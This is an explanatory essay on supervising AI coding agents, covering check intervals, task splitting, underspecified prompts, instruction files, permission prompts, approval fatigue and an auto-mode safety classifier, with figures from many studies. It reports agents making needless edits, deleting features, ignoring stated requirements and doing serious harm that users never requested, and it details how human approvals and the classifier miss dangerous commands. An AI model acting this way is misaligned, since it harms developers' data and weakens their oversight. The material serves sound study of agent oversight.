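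### How often to check

Checking sooner limits the damage from a deviation, but every check takes someone's time. Computer operators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when a crash could wipe out a long calculation. They saved its state at intervals so they could restart from the last save. Saving too often wasted time, but a crash long after the last save meant repeating a lot of work. John Young derived a formula for approximating the best interval in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). With some extra assumptions, the formula also works for coding agents.

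Suppose a check costs C, the agent deviates λ times per hour on average, and an hour of lost work is worth w. A developer who checks every T hours spends C/T per hour on checking. A deviation is equally likely at any moment between two checks, so on average it spoils the second half of the interval, or T/2 hours of work. The total cost per hour is

C/T + λwT/2

Longer intervals make the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

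T* = √(2C/λw)

Suppose a check costs $10, which might be ten minutes of a developer's time, and an hour of lost work costs $20. If the agent deviates once every four hours, λ is 0.25 and T* is two hours. Checks and lost work then cost the developer $5 an hour each, or $10 an hour in total.

If a new model makes a quarter as many mistakes, T* only doubles, to four hours, because of the square root. The developer should then check half as often, and the total cost falls from $10 to $5 an hour.

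The formula assumes that the loss grows in proportion to time. But if later work builds on the mistake, as the refund report did, the loss grows faster. Suppose that a deviation costs $20 × s² after s hours. The average loss over an interval is then $20 × T²/3, and the total cost per hour is

C/T + 20λT²/3

This is lowest when T is the cube root of 3C/(40λ), or about 1.4 hours with the same figures. The best interval isn't much shorter than before, but checking late costs far more:

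| Hours between checks | Cost per hour if the loss grows steadily | Cost per hour if the loss grows with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $21.25 | $20.42 |
| 1 | $12.50 | $11.67 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $11.67 |
| 4 | $12.50 | $29.17 |
| 8 | $21.25 | $107.92 |

When losses build up at a steady rate, checking twice or half as often as necessary raises the total loss only 25% above the minimum, so a rough estimate of λ is enough. When losses grow with the square of time, leaving an agent alone for a working day leads to about ten times the total loss of checking every hour or two. Checking early is therefore safer when a developer is unsure how fast mistakes compound.

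The dollar figures are made up, and METR's horizons can't be used to estimate λ because they measure failures on well-specified tasks. A team could estimate λ from its own history by dividing the number of deviations it has found by the hours its agents have worked. That estimate will be too low if the team has missed some deviations, which is quite likely.

Both versions also assume that every check finds the deviation. This was reasonable for Young because a crashed computer is hard to overlook, but a developer can see a wrong date format and still approve it. If each check has only a 50% chance of finding a deviation, and losses continue at a steady rate until one does, the best interval shrinks from 2 hours to about 1.2 and the cost rises from $10 to about $17 an hour. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each check is an independent chance to find the deviation. A developer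 who doesn't know about the monthly import will probably miss the problem every time, and checking more often won't help.

Cheap automatic checks should run much more often than human ones. If a test run costs ten cents instead of $10, the best interval by the formula is 12 minutes. If those tests catch four-fifths of the deviations, so that only one every 20 hours is left for the developer to find, the best interval for the human check grows from 2 hours to about 4.5. The remaining deviations will tend to be misread intentions, so the developer should use that check to ask whether the agent understood the job rather than to reread code that the tests already cover.

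The formula spaces checks evenly because it assumes a constant risk. But the risk often clusters around a few decisions, such as which function to change, and a check just before one of them can do more good than several checks at fixed times. The formula also doesn't apply to a step like deleting the only copy of a database, because the loss is greater than a few hours of work and a check afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

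### Splitting a task

In Ord's model, splitting a large job into small ones does not by itself stop errors from accumulating, although developers often do it for that reason. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour job, it has a 92% chance of completing each of eight equal pieces, but its chance of getting all eight right is still 50%.

The benefit comes from checking each piece and redoing only the ones that fail. Without a split, the agent needs two attempts on average, or 16 hours of work. With eight pieces it needs about 8.7 one-hour attempts. But the developer now has to make 8.7 checks instead of two. With the same illustrative prices as before, $20 for an hour of work and $10 for a check, the best choice lies in between:

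| Number of pieces | Hours of agent work | Checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 2.0 | $340 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 2.8 | $255 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 4.8 | $238 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 8.7 | $262 |
| 16 | 8.4 | 16.7 | $334 |

Splitting the task in two brings most of the saving. By 16 pieces, the developer spends as much on checks as on the agent's work and has lost nearly everything saved by splitting.

This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often false. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If an agent fails one piece three times, the developer should probably change the instructions or write that piece by hand instead of trying a fourth time. Splitting the task still helps because the developer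 can find the problem piece before the agent builds on it.

Smaller pieces also let the agent work with less text. In Zhao's experiments, models did better on identical steps when the prompt contained only the numbers for those steps. A developer can get a similar benefit by starting a new run for each piece and giving the agent only the files and decisions it needs, but somebody has to work out which ones those are. If the summary for the fourth piece leaves out a decision from the second, the agent may well make a different one, and splitting the task will have caused a deviation that a single run might have avoided.

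A developer who splits a job by feature and tests each one separately may end up with features that work alone but not together, as the SpecBench agents did. At least one test should therefore cover the assembled program. The table does not account for this additional test.

Some tasks, such as debugging a complex system, can hardly be split up, because each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous attempts. METR reserves the term "1,000-hour task" for work like this. It doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, because 1,000 people could each solve one. The Fermat proof was easy to split up, so its success doesn't show that agents can handle an equally long debugging job.

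## How much a prompt can specify

Tests may catch most of an agent's coding mistakes but miss its misunderstandings. A better prompt can prevent some of these misunderstandings. How many depends on how many choices the prompt leaves open and whether the developer knows how to settle them.

### Twelve choices in five words

Suppose the online shop has an order system that anyone with the address can open, and the developer types, "Add authentication to this app." Authentication means checking who a user is, usually with a login. The agent now has to make at least twelve choices that the prompt doesn't mention:

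| Choice | One reasonable answer | Another |
|---|---|---|
| How people log in | Password | Google account |
| Who can create an account | Anyone | Only people an administrator invites |
| Email confirmation | Before the first login | None |
| Password rules | A minimum length | A minimum length and a check against leaked passwords |
| Forgotten passwords | An emailed link | A reset by an administrator |
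| Second login step, such as a code by phone | Optional | Compulsory for administrators |
| Session expiry | After 30 idle minutes | After 30 days |
| Several devices at once | Allowed | Each login ends the previous one |
| Roles | Everyone can do everything | Separate rights for customers, staff and administrators |
| Repeated wrong passwords | Longer waits between attempts | A locked account |
| Logging | Failed logins only | Every login, with its internet address |
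| Public pages | The product catalogue stays open | Everything requires a login |

This request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information the agent needs to build what the developer wants. If the agent has a 90% chance of making each choice as the developer would have, the chance that it gets all twelve choices right is 0.9^12, or 28%. On average, it gets 1.2 of them wrong.

The 28% figure holds only if the choices are independent, and they probably aren't. An agent that mistakes a staff tool for a public website may well get sign-up, roles and public pages wrong together. If the agent always got either all or none of the choices right, its chance of getting all twelve right would be 90%. Some choices are also much easier to guess than others. If the agent had a 99% chance of getting each of nine choices right and a 60% chance for each of the other three, the average would still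 be about 90%, but the chance of getting all twelve right would fall from 28% to 20%.

### Whether a complete specification is just code

The developer could answer all twelve questions in a paragraph, but those answers would raise more. If five wrong passwords lock an account, does a correct one reset the count? Can a stranger lock a customer out on purpose? A prompt that answered every such question would be about as long and precise as the program itself.

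The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic version of this argument in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He doubted that a machine that understood ordinary language would reduce the programmer's work, as people hoped, because the two would still have to communicate, and a poor way of communicating can make more work for both. A formal language has a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense. Ordinary language feels natural, he thought, because it makes it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Gaps can be hard to notice too, as in the request for authentication, which looks complete.

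The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez updates the argument in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). Her example is Symphony, a program from OpenAI that manages coding agents. OpenAI invites people to have an agent build their own version from its specification, in any programming language. Gonzalez points out that much of this document is close to code already. It lists database fields, includes sketches of whole functions, and gives the delay before the nth retry as a formula:

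delay = min(10,000 × 2^(n − 1), maximum)

The result is in milliseconds, so the program waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a default limit of five minutes. Ordinary prose would make this longer and no clearer.

Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even after the error messages stopped, it made no progress on a test job that asked for an empty repository. Symphony's specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code. She also mentions YAML, a widely used data format. Its specification is very detailed and has an official test suite, but most programs that read YAML still don't follow the specification completely.

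A document a sixth as long as the code is still a considerable saving, and one failed attempt can't show whether the fault lay with the specification or the agent. YAML seems to show a different problem, since programmers got it wrong even when they had the details in front of them. Agents have also succeeded in working from a specification. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) introduces whenwords, a library that turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago" and consists only of a specification and tests. Agents have built it in seven languages, but it has just five functions, and every input has a right answer that can be written into a test.

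The argument holds for anyone who wants to settle every choice, but few people do. Syme (2025), in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, argues that apparent ambiguity is often useful generality, and that prompting well often means specifying less. He compares prompting to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the computer may return any answer that meets them. With two options for each of the twelve choices, 4,096 login systems are possible. If the developer cares about only five of the choices, 128 of those systems are acceptable, and five sentences can rule out the rest.

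Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts Dijkstra's point about the precision of formal languages (2025). But in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* (2026), he denies that anyone has to write the whole specification first. He calls specifications "invariably incomplete" and wants people to keep revising them while agents update the code to match. He reports that teams gain the most speed when a specification lets agents work alone for long periods. He gives no figures, however, and has spent months promoting the method, including on the blog of Amazon's coding tool Kiro.

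In principle, the developer's prompt could be even shorter and mention only the one or two choices the agent would otherwise get wrong, but nobody knows which choices those are until the agent has made them.

### Knowledge nobody has written down

A longer prompt also can't include what its author doesn't think of. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a forum post by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, argues that experienced developers couldn't write down everything they know about their software. It would take millions of words, and much would still be missing because it consists of "unknown knowns", things people have never put into words but remember when a task calls for them. For example, a developer may know that one module is best left alone because the last three attempts to change it went badly, or that another team will object to a particular design.

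The post adds that people usually describe what the software should do but not how well it should do it, which leaves out speed, accessibility and some security requirements. These requirements are harder to state and test because they involve trade-offs. The shop's developer would reject a login page that took eight seconds to load, but would be unlikely to mention load time in the prompt.

The code doesn't contain all of this knowledge either. It may show what a function does without recording that a manager asked for it in a meeting. The post's author thinks agents could eventually fill many of these gaps by reading a company's messages, tickets and past changes, but doesn't expect this soon. It would also require the company to keep such records.

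*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined when clients first mentioned requirements missing from their original requests, using software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. On average, 69% of these requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation and 31% came up later. Some of the later ones may have been new ideas rather than things the client already knew, and the timestamps don't show when coding began. Still, these clients were paying thousands of dollars, so they had good reason to be clear at the start.

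### What agents can infer

An agent working on an existing app can get information from the app as well as the prompt. If the shop's database already has a column for each user's role, and its other programs already send email and keep logs in a particular way, the agent can copy those decisions. If the code settles seven of the twelve choices, the agent has a 59% chance of guessing the other five correctly, about twice its chance of guessing all twelve.

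In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how agents cope with missing details by replacing 500 real bug reports with vaguer summaries. When Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't ask for the missing details, it explored the code extensively and tried several solutions. When it could ask, it got the location of the faulty files from the simulated user in only 12% of cases. It solved 61% of the issues where it didn't get the location, so it could often find the files by itself.

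Examples and tests can convey what a prompt leaves out, but agents may read them too narrowly. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an account of building a code-analysis tool with late-2025 models, describes an agent that tended to fit its solution to any example in the request. To tell variables from theorems, it invented rules such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. It did much better once the author described the general approach, which was possible only because the author already had a better solution in mind.

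An agent can also draw the same wrong conclusion every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 bug reports from well-known Python projects. On 19 of the 50, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix failed. The failed fixes for a given bug resembled one another. In one case, the right solution was to delete four lines that silently converted a user's data to another type. In all five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet interpreted the task as adding a warning about the conversion, and added one. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Rerunning an agent is therefore a poor way to find out whether it understood the request.

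### What a change of wording can do

Some changes to a prompt's wording make a large difference. A blog post by ETH Zurich describes an experiment that gave agents 235 reports of bugs that the latest code change had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, and GPT-5.4 mini did so only 24% of the time. When the prompt told it to check whether the bug still existed and to fix it only if so, the figure rose to 77%. When the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first, without mentioning that it could stop there, the figure was only 30%.

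The full paper, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, uses a different set of 200 bug reports. The researchers also tested 150 cases in which a weaker model had attempted a repair and failed, so that the agent still had work to do. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent left the code alone, which was right for the repaired bugs and wrong for the botched ones:

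| Prompt | Repaired, Sonnet 4.6 | Repaired, GPT-5.4 mini | Botched, Sonnet 4.6 | Botched, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix this | 56.5% | 36.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

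Seven (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren’t Broken. The Instructions Are*, argues from the blog post's figures that the model already had the ability and the instruction was at fault. "Fix this bug" implies that there is a bug, much as it would to a junior engineer who doesn't want to return without a fix. Seven, who builds AI coding tools, recommends asking an agent to evaluate an issue and decide whether it calls for any change.

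That is sensible advice, but the results for botched repairs count against his diagnosis. With the best prompt, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone about equally often whether or not the bug was still there. The new wording seems to have made the agents more willing to leave code alone, but not much better at recognising when it needed no changes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the botched cases involved harder bugs. Sonnet 4.6 solved only 27% of them when it started from the original code.

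Newer models still make needless edits. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked agents to review and fix five code changes that were already correct, with 25 runs for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 did so in 80%, and in the other 20% it deleted the feature. When the agents also had an automatic checker that reported no problems, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. This evidence that the code was fine prevented needless edits better than any of the prompts in the earlier experiment.

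A few extra words in a prompt can also limit how much code a model changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) compares a plain request to fix a function with one that adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The addition reduced unnecessary editing in all 50 settings tested, and in 40 of them it raised the share of functions fixed on the first attempt.

Other popular phrases mainly make agents reason more without improving the results. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) ran seven models on 24 coding tasks, changing only the wording of the request, and judged the 4,644 runs with hidden tests. A prompt to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one made the six open models produce 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens. The agents typically worked out about three extra approaches and then discarded them. The success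 rate was 95.2%, against 96.5% for the plain prompt, which isn't a meaningful difference. Prompts to think deeply or to be certain also increased reasoning without improving success. Repeating the task word for word added almost no reasoning, so the increase came from what the prompts asked for, not from their length.

However, a plain prompt already had a 96.5% success rate, so the extra approaches had little room to help. Few of the tasks involved choosing an architecture, where comparing approaches seems most likely to be worthwhile.

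The same study found a risk in prompts that save money. Wording that set a narrow scope and told the agent when to stop did no harm on clear tasks. On one ambiguous task, however, the agent failed in three of five runs with this wording because it never opened a file in the repository that contained the missing requirements. It failed in none with the plain prompt. A developer who wants a quick, small change should still tell the agent to look for written requirements.

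Prompt wording has helped much less with misunderstandings. Mehta told agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing anything. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%, neither a real change. GPT-5's rate was 44.0% when it was told to write a failing test first. An agent that has misread a bug report can still state its misreading and write a test for it. The statement might be more useful to a person who could correct it, but nobody was reading it in this experiment.

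### Instruction files and long lists of requirements

A developer who has settled the twelve choices can record them in an instruction file for every later run. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, summarise two studies with conflicting results on whether such files help. Lulla and colleagues found that curated files cut running time by 28.6% on focused changes, but didn't measure whether the code was right. An earlier study by Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by a model lowered success rates by about 3%. Agents followed the files very literally, using one tool 160 times as often when the file named it.

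Shepard and Albrecht think the difference lies in how people produce the files. In their method, a model invents ten small bugs in a project, tries to fix each one using the current instruction file, grades its attempts and revises the file where it fell short. After three to five rounds, the file contains advice such as which module to trace for a certain kind of bug. They tested the method with a small open model on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bug reports with tests. The model solved 25.5% with no file, 28.3% with a general guide and 33.0% with the refined file.

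The refined file mostly helped the agent find the right place to work. With the file, the agent produced a usable patch for 14.5 percentage points more of the bugs than without one, but about 59% of its usable patches were correct either way. The model could read only about 16,000 tokens at a time, so it probably needed this help more than today's leading agents do. Guidance tuned for this model disrupted another one, which suggests that a team may have to revise its file when it changes models.

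The instruction file also needs revising when the code changes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file recommended one convention and all the code used another, to simulate a team that had changed its practice without updating the file. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

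Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. AI companies train models to give tool output less authority, so that a command hidden in a web page can't take over the agent. This also gives less reason to expect agents to pick up a team's habits from its code, at least where a file contradicts them.

The researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report every conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed. In these projects, though, the documentation was always the outdated source. If a team documents a new convention before changing the code, an agent following this instruction would keep using the old one. The conflict reports are useful in both situations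 if somebody reads them.

Another drawback of adding instructions is that agents sometimes break them, as Luu's did. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents that read a requirement and decide they can handle it differently. Asking GPT-5.6 Luna directly whether it had done this left its success rate at 43.4%. The rate rose to 49.6% when the researchers had the model report such choices as an adviser, then return to the developer's role and reconsider them.

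Even a complete specification doesn't guarantee a program that meets every requirement. When Li and colleagues gave the same model complete requirements, with about five important ones per job, it passed every test on 75% of jobs. As a rough estimate, if each requirement had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 94.5%, and a job with 20 requirements would come out entirely right only about a third of the time. The true decline is likely to be slower, because failures probably cluster in the harder jobs.

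### Asking or guessing

The agent could also ask. Each question interrupts somebody, while each guess risks having to redo the work. If p is the chance that a guess is right, q is the cost of answering a question and R is the cost of redoing the work, the agent should ask when

q < (1 − p)R

Suppose answering a question takes the developer two minutes, and the agent is 90% sure of its guess. If the guess is about session expiry, fixing a wrong one takes five minutes. Guessing therefore wastes half a minute on average, so the agent should guess. If a wrong guess means redesigning the roles, which takes four hours, guessing wastes 24 minutes on average and the agent should ask. This calculation assumes that somebody is there to answer and would notice a wrong guess. At night a question can hold up the work for hours, and a developer may not notice for months that sessions never expire.

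*Why Software Automation Is Hard* describes a trade-off with no perfect solution. Developers complain when agents make assumptions, but an agent that checked every one would never get anything done.

Coding agents can do much better when they ask for important details missing from a prompt. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving a second model the full bug report and having it answer the agent's questions. Being able to ask raised success rates by up to 74% compared with guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while the weakest model reached 54%. But the models hardly ever asked unless the prompt required it, and most were poor at telling a vague report from a complete one. The two Claude Sonnet models were best at this, with accuracies of 84% and 89%.

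Those models are old now, but Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with recent ones. They turned 100 Upwork jobs into tasks with an incomplete request, and a second model with the full requirements played the client. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked, but only before it started coding. These are the shares of jobs that passed every test:

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
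|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the performance gap between working from an incomplete request and working from complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, had a 67% pass rate after asking questions.

The agent's scores without asking questions probably understate how well guessing works. The tests could run a program only if it took its inputs and returned its outputs in a particular form, and the agent could get some of those details only from the client. A sensible program that used a different form would have failed, though a real client might have accepted it. The simulated client was also unusually helpful. It was always available and had access to every requirement, and another model checked its answers before the agent received them.

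Which questions the agent asks matters more than how many. In the version of the login example where nine choices are 99% safe and three are only 60% safe, asking about the three uncertain ones raises the chance of getting everything right from 20% to 91%. Asking about three of the safe ones takes as much of the developer's time but leaves the chance at 20%.

A model can find the choices a request leaves open by writing several programs from it and comparing how they behave. If one version locks an account after five wrong passwords and another doesn't, the request doesn't specify whether to lock it. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that an earlier method based on this idea asked many unnecessary questions. Its own method keeps only the questions whose answers would change what the program does, and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another. On a set of programming problems, this method found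 the important questions with fewer irrelevant ones than the methods it was compared with. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 underspecified tasks, adds that unnecessary questions can fill the agent's context with material it can't use, which offsets what it learns from them.

However, comparing versions won't prompt a question if they all make the same assumption, as the agents in Mehta's experiment often did. The developer may not know the answer yet either. For example, people at the shop might not think to mention that the warehouse staff share one account on four tablets until the new system lets only one tablet stay logged in.

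## What people catch when they approve actions and review code

When a prompt leaves a choice open and the agent guesses wrong without asking, someone has to catch the mistake later. Developers usually get two chances, first when the agent asks permission for an action and then when it hands over the finished code. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much people catch at each point.

### One dangerous command

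Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it tested how well people handle permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

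The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that replaces the developer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is called approval fatigue, in which people who have approved dozens of harmless requests stop reading new ones.

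The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. Using both human approval and the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects or risking their own data, and they may have assumed (correctly) that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Developers would probably read a command aimed at their own database more carefully, and would know better than a tester whether that database was live. But the testers also had reasons to do well, since they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what any particular developer would catch. The decline during a session probably applies more widely, because harmless prompts pile up in real projects too.

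Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, in which a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does give a rate for an earlier version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. However, that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In the post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

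### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. The low rate for permission prompts doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also reject 3% if only 3% of commands were unwanted. Plans contain more to disagree with, and users often send one back to request changes rather than to refuse it. Still, the difference suggests that people do use their judgement when they have something to evaluate.

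Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

The company also compared harm under the two systems, using sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, Claude had done serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions in auto mode.

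This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users choose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because the work is risky. Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged. If each mode had 63 harmful sessions, but the software flagged 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,600 in auto mode, the percentages would match Anthropic's even though neither mode had prevented more harm.

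*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever that script contains. Reports of damage can't show how often prompts prevented it, but they show why reading the prompt may not be enough.

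### When a check pays for itself

A check is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs. Suppose p is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that the check catches, L is the loss from a harmful action and k is the cost of checking. The check pays when

p × c × L > k

Suppose one action in 10,000 would cause a loss of $50,000, and a developer whose time costs $100 an hour spends ten seconds on each prompt. The check costs $0.28, and a perfect reviewer would save $5 per prompt. With the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, the savings are much smaller:

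| Check | Catch rate | Average saving per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | $0.85 |
| Person, on average | 13.6% | $0.68 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.25 |
| Classifier | 89% | $4.45 |
| Person, if the classifier has already checked | 0.6% | $0.03 |

A ten-second human check is worth making only if it catches at least 5.6% of harmful actions. The average tester catches enough to meet that threshold, but the tired tester doesn't. If the classifier has already checked the action, the human check costs about ten times what it saves.

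Whether a review is worth its cost depends heavily on the action. If only one test run in a million could do this much damage, a perfect reviewer would save an average of five cents per run, which is less than ten seconds of their time costs. But if deleting the old column of customers' names from the shop's database has a one in 100 chance of causing the same loss, a 20-minute check costing $33 pays for itself by catching only 7% of the mistakes. Anthropic likewise recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

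The rule treats each prompt separately, but every unnecessary prompt also makes people less attentive to the others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, a closed-off environment where commands can run without approval, cut the number of prompts by 84%. If a sandbox removes 84 harmless prompts from a session that would otherwise have 100, and the developer then catches 17% of dangerous commands instead of 13.6%, the average saving for the session rises from $68 to $85, while the cost of checking falls from $28 to about $4. This works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

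### Showing what an action would do

An approval prompt can also be more useful if it contains better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the file contains the raw invoices.

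The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent doing office work, and half the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
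| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment supports giving people more information but doesn't show how best to organise it. Even with the short description, volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The volunteers had only 12 decisions to make and soon had reason to expect unsafe requests, whereas a developer might see thousands of harmless prompts before a dangerous one.

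If the improvement carried over to coding, the fullest prompt would be worth the extra time for the $50,000 risk above. It would save another $1.54 per prompt on average, and the extra 17 seconds would cost $0.47. People would also refuse about six more safe requests in every 100, which would add $0.20 per prompt if each refusal took two minutes to sort out. But reading 100 such prompts would take 55 minutes, so a team should reserve them for actions that could do real damage.

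The developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. This is a problem for agents like Hedwig, which ask less often after repeated approvals, because an approval gives them the same signal whether or not the developer read the edit.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

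Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that they mostly step in for reasons that permission prompts don't address:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
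| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The invoice bug belongs at the top of this table. Auto mode wouldn't have caught it either, because its classifier doesn't review edits to files inside the project folder, according to Anthropic.

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The kind of work would probably matter more if people chose their checkpoints by the risk of the task. Some of the remaining 70.3% could still reflect judgments of risk, since developers may disagree about which work is risky, but it also includes measurement error. Developers gave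 agents somewhat more autonomy in testing, where 53% chose 4 or 5, than in planning, where 34% did.

About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so how carefully developers review code is a poor predictor of how closely they read permission prompts.

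The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes any developer who often approves just one of the survey's seven types of action without a close look, even if it is a harmless web request. The most common type was access to the internet and other outside services, at 36% of all respondents. But 21% said they often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without a close look, which is harder to defend.

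Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who hand over more work may both hear about more problems and get more approval prompts, but a survey can't show whether this explains the association. People who inspected diffs, which show the old and new code together, did look more closely at four types of action, including destructive commands.

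Supervision is also tiring. Although 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Restarts and shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about forms of oversight and found that they rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the others mostly glanced at it. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already split their work into small, quick tasks. The developers noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

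When developers noticed a problem, correcting the agent midway often didn't work. One developer found that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This fits the finding in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when their input contains earlier ones. The earlier mistakes stay in the input after a correction but not after a restart.

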